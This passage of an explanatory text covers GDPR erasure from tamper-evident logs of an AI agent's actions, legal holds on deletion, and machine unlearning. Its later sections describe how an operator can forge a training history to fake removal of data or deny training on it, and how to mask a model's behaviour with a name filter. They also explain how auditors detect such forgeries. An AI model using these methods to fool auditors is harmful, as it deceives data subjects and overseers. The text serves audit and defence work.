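The law firm's commitments belong in the third row. "Perfectly hiding" means that even unlimited computing power couldn't reveal the data, and a salted SHA-256 hash doesn't meet that standard. The firm's design avoids the problem in the first row, because the encrypted payload is stored outside the chain and the firm can delete both it and the key.

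Parts of the guidelines don't apply to a chain that a single organisation controls, such as the firm's own log, but the board says the same measures may be useful there. If the firm anchored its log on a public blockchain, it would have to consider the guidelines in full.

The EDPB does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse. It warns in its guidelines that an organisation that hasn't planned for deletion may have to delete the whole blockchain. Caglayan Aksoy, Aksoy and Cantisani objected to this in the consultation on the 2025 draft, arguing that the guidelines overlooked how blockchains work, but the warning is still in the final text. In its report on the consultation, the EDPB (2026) also rejected requests to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant, so a vendor that advertises "GDPR-compliant" hashing is claiming more than the board has accepted.

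A 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court suggests that the same hash can be personal data for one party and not for another. In *EDPS v SRB*, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that such data are personal data for a recipient that has means it could reasonably use to identify the people, but not automatically for every recipient. They remained personal data for the agency, which could match the codes to names. The agency had to judge its duty to inform people from its own position when it collected the comments.

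For the law firm, the commitment c07a is personal data as long as the firm has Duarte's payload and salt. A witness that holds only signed heads has no realistic way to connect them with her. Once the firm has destroyed the payload, key and salt, the commitment alone probably isn't personal data for the firm either. But the court didn't rule on hashes, and the firm would have to show that no copy of the salt survived. PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026) reports that the EDPB also adopted guidelines on anonymisation at its July session, so the firm's lawyers should check those too.

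### What metadata reveals

The rest of the entry may still identify Duarte after the commitment has become useless. Entry 2 records that the agent sent an email on 2 April. If the firm's calendar shows work on only one case that day, and Duarte was the only witness, a reader could infer that the email concerned Duarte. The EDPB warns that identifiers, event logs and similar traces can be personal data if they identify someone directly or indirectly.

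Other designs leave more information behind. The entries that Bindschaedler and colleagues hash contain the tool's name and the exact time in plain text. An auditor could match that time to the mail server's log and find the recipient. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, and say this depends partly on whether somebody can link such metadata to a person.

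The firm can't remove these details later because the chain's hashes cover them, so when it writes the entry, it has to decide how much to leave outside the payload. For example, a date reveals less than a time to the second, but it makes it harder to establish the order of events across several logs. The deletion entry needs the same care, because "Erased at Ines Duarte's request" would keep her name in the log permanently. The firm therefore puts the details of the request in an encrypted payload, which it can destroy when it no longer needs them.

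### When a court orders the opposite

A court can also forbid deletion. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The order came in copyright lawsuits brought by The New York Times and others. OpenAI normally removes a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it. The publishers argued that users who had asked ChatGPT for paywalled articles might be especially likely to delete their chats.

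OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy promises to users, most of whom had nothing to do with the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. It covered most consumer accounts, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or business customers whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing their data. In October, Wang approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve chats as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already preserved and continue preserving data from accounts the publishers had identified.

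For more than four months, deleting a chat hid it from the user but didn't erase it. A deletion log should have separate entries for the user's request, the legal hold (a duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit) that suspended the deletion, and the company's eventual destruction of the key. If the software wrote "deleted" when the user clicked the button, the entry would be false during the hold, even though every hash would verify.

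The order could affect every customer except those whose data OpenAI never stored. A firm that does store payloads needs a way to pause automatic key destruction for only the relevant entries. It could also encrypt the held keys for a neutral person appointed by the court and delete its own copies. Staff could then no longer read the payloads, but the court could still get them.

The GDPR's right to erasure doesn't apply where an organisation needs the data for legal claims. If Duarte's data were in the email of 6 March that the newspaper obtained, the firm could refuse to erase it while the client's lawsuit continued. But the GDPR recognises only legal obligations in EU or member state law. A US court order doesn't by itself count as one, so a company with users in Europe may need a separate justification for keeping their data.

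Deleting too much also carries legal risk. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a US federal court can order measures to make up for lost electronic evidence if a firm expected a lawsuit but failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the evidence, and nothing can replace it. The court can presume that the evidence was unfavourable to the firm only if it finds that the firm meant to deprive the other side of it. The log of deletions may be the best evidence of what the firm intended.

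### Telling deletion from concealment

Suppose the firm destroys the payload of the disputed email and adds an entry that reads "erasure request". The chain still verifies and the stated reason is lawful, but the firm wrote that entry and benefits if the email disappears. The client therefore needs someone outside the firm to confirm four facts about the deletion.

| Fact | Who could confirm it | What would look suspicious |
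|---|---|---|
| Authority | The person who asked, with a signed request | The only request came from the firm's own staff |
| Reason | An outside privacy adviser | The stated reason doesn't fit the type of data |
| Scope | The auditor, who compares the request with the deleted entries | The firm also deleted entries that don't concern the person |
| Timing | A time-stamping authority or a witness | The request arrived after the client complained |

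None of these signs is proof. Duarte might make her request after the client complains because she learned of the leak from the complaint. The number of deletions can also mislead. Suppose the firm normally erases 1% of payloads but has erased three of the eight that concern a disputed case. If deletions were independent, the chance of at least three would be about 1 in 19,000. But one person's data often appear in several entries about the same case, so a single honest request could explain all three. The auditor should therefore check the deletions against the request rather than the firm's average rate.

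The confirmation has to come before the firm destroys the key, because afterwards nobody can check what the payload contained. The adviser may need to read the payload to judge the scope, which exposes Duarte's data to one more person. For routine requests, the adviser could check the request itself and read only a random sample of the payloads. For entries that concern an open dispute, it would be reasonable to check every payload.

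The firm could also prevent itself from destroying evidence alone. It would keep a working copy of each key and split a spare copy among three outsiders, any two of whom could rebuild it. A cloud provider would hold the encrypted payloads and refuse to delete them without the outsiders' consent. If the firm destroyed its own copy of a key to hide an email, two of the outsiders could still rebuild the key. After a genuine deletion request, at least two of them would have to destroy their shares. But Duarte would depend on more people to carry out her request, and one careless backup of a share could undermine it.

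Outsiders can confirm that the firm had a good reason to destroy a key, but they can't easily confirm that it destroyed the key. An employee could have copied the key the day before, and the log would look the same. A hardware security module, which creates keys and is designed never to release them, can help. If the key never left the module, the module can sign a statement that it has deleted the key. The client then has to trust the module's maker, and to trust that nobody saved a copy of the email itself.

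## Can a log show that data was removed from a trained model?

When the law firm destroyed the payload of its email about Ines Duarte, her medical history disappeared from the log. But suppose the firm had already fine-tuned its agent's model on 4,000 summaries, including the one about her. Each training step that used her summary changed the weights slightly, and every later step started from the changed weights. Deleting the file doesn't undo this. Machine unlearning means trying to remove the effect of particular data from a trained model, and the result is usually compared with a model retrained from scratch without that data. Because retraining is expensive, approximate methods adjust the finished weights instead, aiming for something close to what retraining would have produced.

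### Different data, same weights

The firm could retrain and show Duarte the new weights, but they wouldn't prove anything. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, point out that different datasets can lead to nearly the same weights. A training step averages the changes that the items in a batch call for. In a toy model with a single weight, two batches might look like this:

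| Batch | Change from each item | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| With Duarte's summary | +6 (hers), −2, +2 | +2 |
| Without it | +1, +3, +2 | +2 |

Both batches have the same effect, so nobody can tell from the resulting weight which one the firm used. In a real model, millions of weights have to match at once, so the match is usually only approximate. Large batches make it closer. If b is the batch size and σ² measures how much the changes vary between items, then

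```
chance that a batch's average is at least ε from the overall average ≤ σ² / (b × ε²)
```

With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, the chance is at most 10% for batches of 1,000 items and 1% for batches of 10,000. Two large batches from the same source will therefore probably produce very similar steps, even if they contain different items.

An operator can use this to forge a training history. The operator takes the real record, finds each step that used the disputed item, and replaces that step's batch with one that lacks the item but has almost the same effect, leaving the checkpoints unchanged. An auditor who replays the steps, as in Proof-of-Learning, finds that each one still leads to the next checkpoint within the tolerance. Proof-of-Learning was designed to stop thieves who had only the finished model, but the operator has the entire real record and needs to change only a few steps.

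Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small classifier of handwritten digits. For each step, they drew random batches without the disputed item and kept the one whose update came closest to the logged checkpoint. The remaining distance was below 0.0001, and about 0.000001 with batches of 1,000.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable claim an operator can make is that it ran a particular algorithm designed for outsiders to check. This is a serious problem for approximate methods that measure success by closeness to a retrained model. If training without the item could have led to the original weights, the operator could leave the model unchanged and declare the item removed. Thudi and colleagues don't claim that their forgeries would pass every check, and they expect an arms race between forgers and auditors.

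### Denying that the data was ever used

An operator can also use a forged history to deny that it ever trained on an item. Suppose the novelist runs a membership inference test, which estimates from a model's output whether an item was in the training data, and the result indicates that her book was. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) show in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* how the operator could respond with a training record that leads to almost the same model without her book. They call this record a proof of repudiation. It shows only that the operator could have trained the model without the book, but they argue that this raises a reasonable doubt. In a civil copyright case, this doubt might not defeat the novelist's claim, because she would normally need to show only that the operator probably used her book.

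Kong and colleagues reduced the computation needed to prepare such records for a whole dataset by splitting the data into a few groups at each step and finding one replacement batch for all the items in a group. They counted a forgery as successful if membership tests gave the same results for the forged model as for the original. They succeeded for at least 98.8% of the images in a set of handwritten digits and 87.8% in a set of small photographs.

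The method fails for unusual items, because no other data has a similar effect on the weights. It also fails if the challenger knows how many items the dataset held, since the forged record has at least one fewer. If the operator had committed to the size of its dataset before training, the novelist would have had that number.

### Can an auditor detect the forgery?

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) object in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that the earlier papers never compared the errors in their forgeries with the errors in an honest replay. Suliman and colleagues measured both, and the table shows the errors for the same type of digit classifier that Thudi and colleagues used. The last row shows Thudi and colleagues' own best result.

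| What the auditor replays | Largest error, roughly |
|---|---|
| Honest run, same type of GPU | 0.00000001 |
| Honest run, different type of GPU | 0.0000001 |
| Honest run with deterministic operations, same type of GPU | 0 |
| Honest run with deterministic operations, different type of GPU | 0.000001 |
| Forged run, batches of 1,000 | 0.000001, before hardware errors |

An auditor with the right GPU could easily reject the forgery, because its error is about 100 times what an honest run would produce. An auditor with a different GPU might have to accept it. Suliman and colleagues also point out that an auditor who sets the limit at 0.00000001 after testing one type of GPU will reject an honest run from another.

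Forgeries were much worse when every item in a batch had to be replaced. Their errors were at least 10,000 times the largest error from an honest replay at two common levels of numerical precision, and about 100 times at a third, coarser level. When only one item had to be replaced, some errors were close to those of an honest replay, while others were nearly 100,000 times larger. The forgery worked best when the model already predicted the item well, because such an item hardly changes the weights.

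Suliman and colleagues conclude that existing forgeries can't fool a well-informed auditor. Baluta and colleagues, whose work they discuss, would reject any error at all, arguing that the same software, hardware and random seeds should reproduce a run exactly. That is a good rule if the auditor can get the same hardware. But the largest model Suliman and colleagues tested had under six million parameters, and Duarte's case favours a forger because there is only one item to hide among thousands.

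### What an earlier commitment changes

A forged history is useful only if the operator can still choose which history to present. Suppose the firm logged a hash of every batch and checkpoint during training, and witnesses countersigned the log heads. When Duarte complains, the auditor already holds a commitment to the real batches, and a forged batch that omits her summary won't match it.

The log would also expose a fake retraining. In Thudi and colleagues' method, the forged record reuses the original checkpoints, so their hashes would match those in the original log. Real retraining would normally produce different weights, starting at the first step that had used her summary.

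Committing early doesn't help if the operator forges the record before it commits. A company that expected the novelist to sue could train on her book and log a replacement batch in its place. If it tried 200 candidates for each forged step, as Kong and colleagues did, each search would take roughly as much computation as 200 training steps. That is a small fraction of a long run if the book fills only one step. This forgery would be harder if the company had to derive the data order from the dataset, as Choi and colleagues propose, because it couldn't choose the replacement batch freely.

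### A log designed for deletion

Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, a paper revised in 2026, describes training software that logs what it needs to remove data exactly. A GPU often can't process a whole batch at once, so the software divides it into microbatches and adds up their effects before updating the weights. For each microbatch it writes a record of 32 bytes:

| Field | Bytes | Use |
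|---|---|---|
| Tag for the item identifiers | 8 | Checks that the items and their order match a separate list |
| Random seed | 8 | Reproduces random choices |
| Learning rate | 4 | Sets the size of the update |
| Step number | 4 | Shows which update the microbatch belongs to |
| Length | 2 | Gives the number of items |
| Flags | 2 | Mark the last microbatch before an update |
| Checksum | 4 | Detects accidental damage |

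The software keeps the identifiers in a separate list, not in the records. For the largest model tested, the records and the list took up 4.1 MB, or 0.037% of the 11.1 GB needed for one checkpoint, so the checkpoints account for nearly all the storage.

When somebody asks for items to be deleted, the software does the following:

1. It finds the first step that used any of the items and loads the latest checkpoint from before that step.
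2. It makes a new copy of the training data without the items.
3. It replays all the later steps with the recorded seeds, learning rates and order. Wherever a deleted item used to be, it inserts dummy text with a weight of zero.
4. It hashes the final weights and the optimizer state.

The software adds up the effects of the items instead of averaging them, because with an average, deleting one of three items would raise each remaining item's share from a third to a half. If a step has no items left, the software skips the update, since the optimizer can change the weights even without new data.

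Abdullah X compared each result with a reference run that read from the original data but gave the deleted items zero weight. The final weights and optimizer state matched bit for bit.

| Model | Items deleted | Numbers compared in the model | Original run | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 1,013 of 20,256 | 162,322,944 | 370 seconds | 311 seconds |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1,013 of 20,256 | 2,775,208,960 | 3,183 seconds | 3,136 seconds |
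| Llama 3.2 1B | 400 of 4,000 | 1,498,482,688 | 1,723 seconds | 1,715 seconds |

The smallest model also matched in three other tests, where the deleted items came from the early, middle or late part of the run.

These results show that the replay doesn't need the deleted text. They are weaker evidence that the software is correct, because the replay and the reference run share most of their code, so a bug could affect both in the same way. Each run used a single GPU with fixed software and settings, whereas companies train large models on many GPUs. Abdullah X also started from models that other developers had trained. If the law firm's base model had learned about Duarte from a news article, replaying the firm's fine-tuning wouldn't remove that knowledge.

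### What deletion costs

The replay has to start before the first deleted item, so the amount of computation depends on where that item falls. If m deleted items are spread at random through a run that uses each item once, the first falls on average about 1/(m + 1) of the way through. Even with a checkpoint saved just before that item, the software has to replay an average of about m/(m + 1) of the run.

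| Items deleted | Average position of the first | Share of the run to replay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| 400 | 0.25% | 99.75% |
| 1,013 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Deleting 400 scattered items therefore takes almost as much computation as repeating the whole run. Most fine-tuning uses each item several times, which increases the share of the run that must be replayed. With five passes through the data, as in the Llama test, a single item first appears on average 10% of the way through the run, so removing Duarte's summary alone would mean replaying about 90% of it.

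Deletion takes less computation if the items are close together near the end of training. In the Pythia 160M tests, deleting 203 late items required replaying 41% of the steps, while deleting 20 early items required replaying all of them. A firm could therefore train last on the data it is most likely to have to delete. It could also handle requests together. In a run with one pass, handling twenty single-item requests separately would take about as much computation as ten full runs, while one replay for all twenty would take less than one full run. The GDPR's usual limit of one month restricts how long the firm can wait to combine requests. Abdullah X tested only single requests, not a series of them.

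An older method called SISA reduces the amount of retraining by dividing the data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. To delete one item, the operator retrains only the model trained on the part that contained it. With 20 parts, that would be about 5% of the work. But deleting 400 scattered items would almost certainly require retraining all 20 models.

### Replay and retraining give different models

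Suppose a run has two batches, ABCD and EFGH, and someone asks the firm to delete B. Abdullah X's replay leaves B's place empty and uses A_CD and EFGH. An ordinary retraining run would close the gap and use ACDE and FGH. Both use the same items, but in the retraining run E affects an earlier step, and in a long run the number of steps and the random choices may also change. In the Pythia 160M tests, retraining with the gaps closed never gave the same weights as the replay.

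Neither result is wrong, but an auditor has to know which one the operator promised. If the firm closed the gaps and the auditor compared the firm's model with the replay, the hashes would differ, and the auditor might wrongly accuse the firm of keeping the data. A contract or order that says only "retrain without the data" doesn't specify which result is required.

Cohen, Kohen and colleagues argue in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* that even aiming for perfect retraining can put at risk the data of people who remain in the dataset. For example, if a website publishes the median of a list of salaries, someone who planted several false entries could delete them one at a time and learn other people's salaries as the median moves to them.

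### What has to exist before the request

The firm has to prepare for this method before Duarte writes to it, because it needs the records, the list of identifiers and a checkpoint from before her summary first appeared, all made during the original run. All checkpoints saved after the summary appeared carry its effect, so the firm also has to delete or replace them.

The list may contain personal data. If the identifier of Duarte's summary is "duarte-medical-history", her name and the summary's subject stay in the log after the text is deleted. Abdullah X suggests identifiers made with a secret key, which reveal nothing to outsiders. The firm still needs to find her items when she asks. It could keep an encrypted index and destroy her entry after the replay, as it does with payloads in its agent's log.

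Abdullah X's system doesn't protect its hashes from a dishonest operator, so outsiders also need copies of the log's signed heads from before the request. The log then shows the auditor which steps used Duarte's summary. If the firm had kept the old checkpoints and only labelled her summary as deleted, those steps would fail a replay. A more careful dishonest firm could carry out those steps correctly and switch back to the old weights in one false step elsewhere. To rule that out, the auditor has to replay everything from the first affected step or obtain a proof that covers every step.

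### Cryptographic proofs of unlearning

The firm could prove a retraining run without giving the auditor its clients' files by using a trusted execution environment or a zero-knowledge proof, as for any other training run. But Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *zkUnlearner* that neither stops forging by itself. Both can show that the operator trained on certain batches, but the operator may have chosen those batches to imitate the deleted data. In *zkUnlearner*, a verifiable random function picks the batches, making random-looking choices that the operator can't influence and outsiders can check.

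To delete data, the operator commits to a table of bits that switch pieces of the data on or off, then proves that it retrained with the table applied. A piece can be a whole item, a label, or part of an item, such as the pixels that show a face. Because the dataset and the equations stay the same size, outsiders can't see which pieces the operator removed or how many, both of which an earlier system revealed.

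Removing one item does not remove the effect of its near-duplicates, such as a copy of the same medical letter about Duarte in another client's file. The operator therefore has to prove how closely each item's effect on the weights resembles the deleted item's, and the system flags close matches. Somebody still has to decide what to do about them. A second copy of Duarte's letter is also her personal data, so the firm would probably have to remove both. But if the match is another person's letter about the same illness, that person may never have asked for its removal.

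Proving a whole retraining run would be slow. The Llama run had 625 steps, and proving that many would take 21 to 43 hours at the speeds Xia and colleagues report for the fine-tuning system VeriLoRA. Abdullah X's replay of the run's steps took 29 minutes. The comparison is rough because the models and hardware differ.

### Tests of the model's behaviour

Duarte might prefer to test the model by asking it about her illness. This would show her whether the model reveals her history in answer to those questions, but not whether the firm removed the summary's effect. The firm could pass the test by adding a filter that blocks her name, without changing the weights.

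Methods that change the weights can also leave more information in the model than tests detect. Abdullah X cites two 2025 papers on this problem. Du and colleagues found that models could still leak private information after text-based unlearning, and Xiaoyu Xu and colleagues found that further training can sometimes quickly restore what a model had apparently lost.

Tests can also miss a real deletion. Abdullah X ran a standard set of unlearning tests on the Llama model before and after the exact replay. One measure of how well the model reproduced the deleted answers was 0.345 before deletion and 0.348 after, although the replay had given all 400 items zero weight. The original run may have taught the model very little about these items, but Abdullah X didn't test the model before fine-tuning, so the cause is unclear. An auditor relying on these scores would have seen no sign of the deletion.

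Some researchers nevertheless want to define unlearning by a model's output. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) accepts that outsiders generally can't audit a comparison with a retrained model, and proposes a statistical test for whether the output is independent of the data to be removed. This could suit Duarte if she mainly wants the model to stop revealing her history, but it wouldn't suit the novelist if she wants to know whether the company kept a model it trained on her book.

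### When a regulator orders deletion

Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete whole models, which avoids the question of whether one item's effect remains. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had kept the photos of users who deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them, and had used faces from users' photos to develop facial recognition technology.

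The FTC's order gave Everalbum 90 days to delete any models and algorithms it had developed, even in part, with biometric data from its app's users. The company had to confirm the deletion in a written statement to the FTC, sworn under penalty of perjury. The order didn't require hashes, a training log or an independent check of the deletion, although the FTC could demand further reports and inspect records.

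People who sign a sworn statement have a strong reason to be honest, but they also have to know which models the order covers. Everalbum's staff would have had to trace every model that used the photos, including later versions built on earlier ones. A signed version history that linked each model to its dataset and base model would have given them a list of these models, which the FTC could have compared with the statement. Without such a history, an honest employee might overlook a fine-tuned copy that another team had made.

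No log could have shown that every copy was gone, since an employee might have saved the weights on a private drive. If the FTC had held the hashes of the deleted models, it could at least have recognised an exact copy that turned up later.
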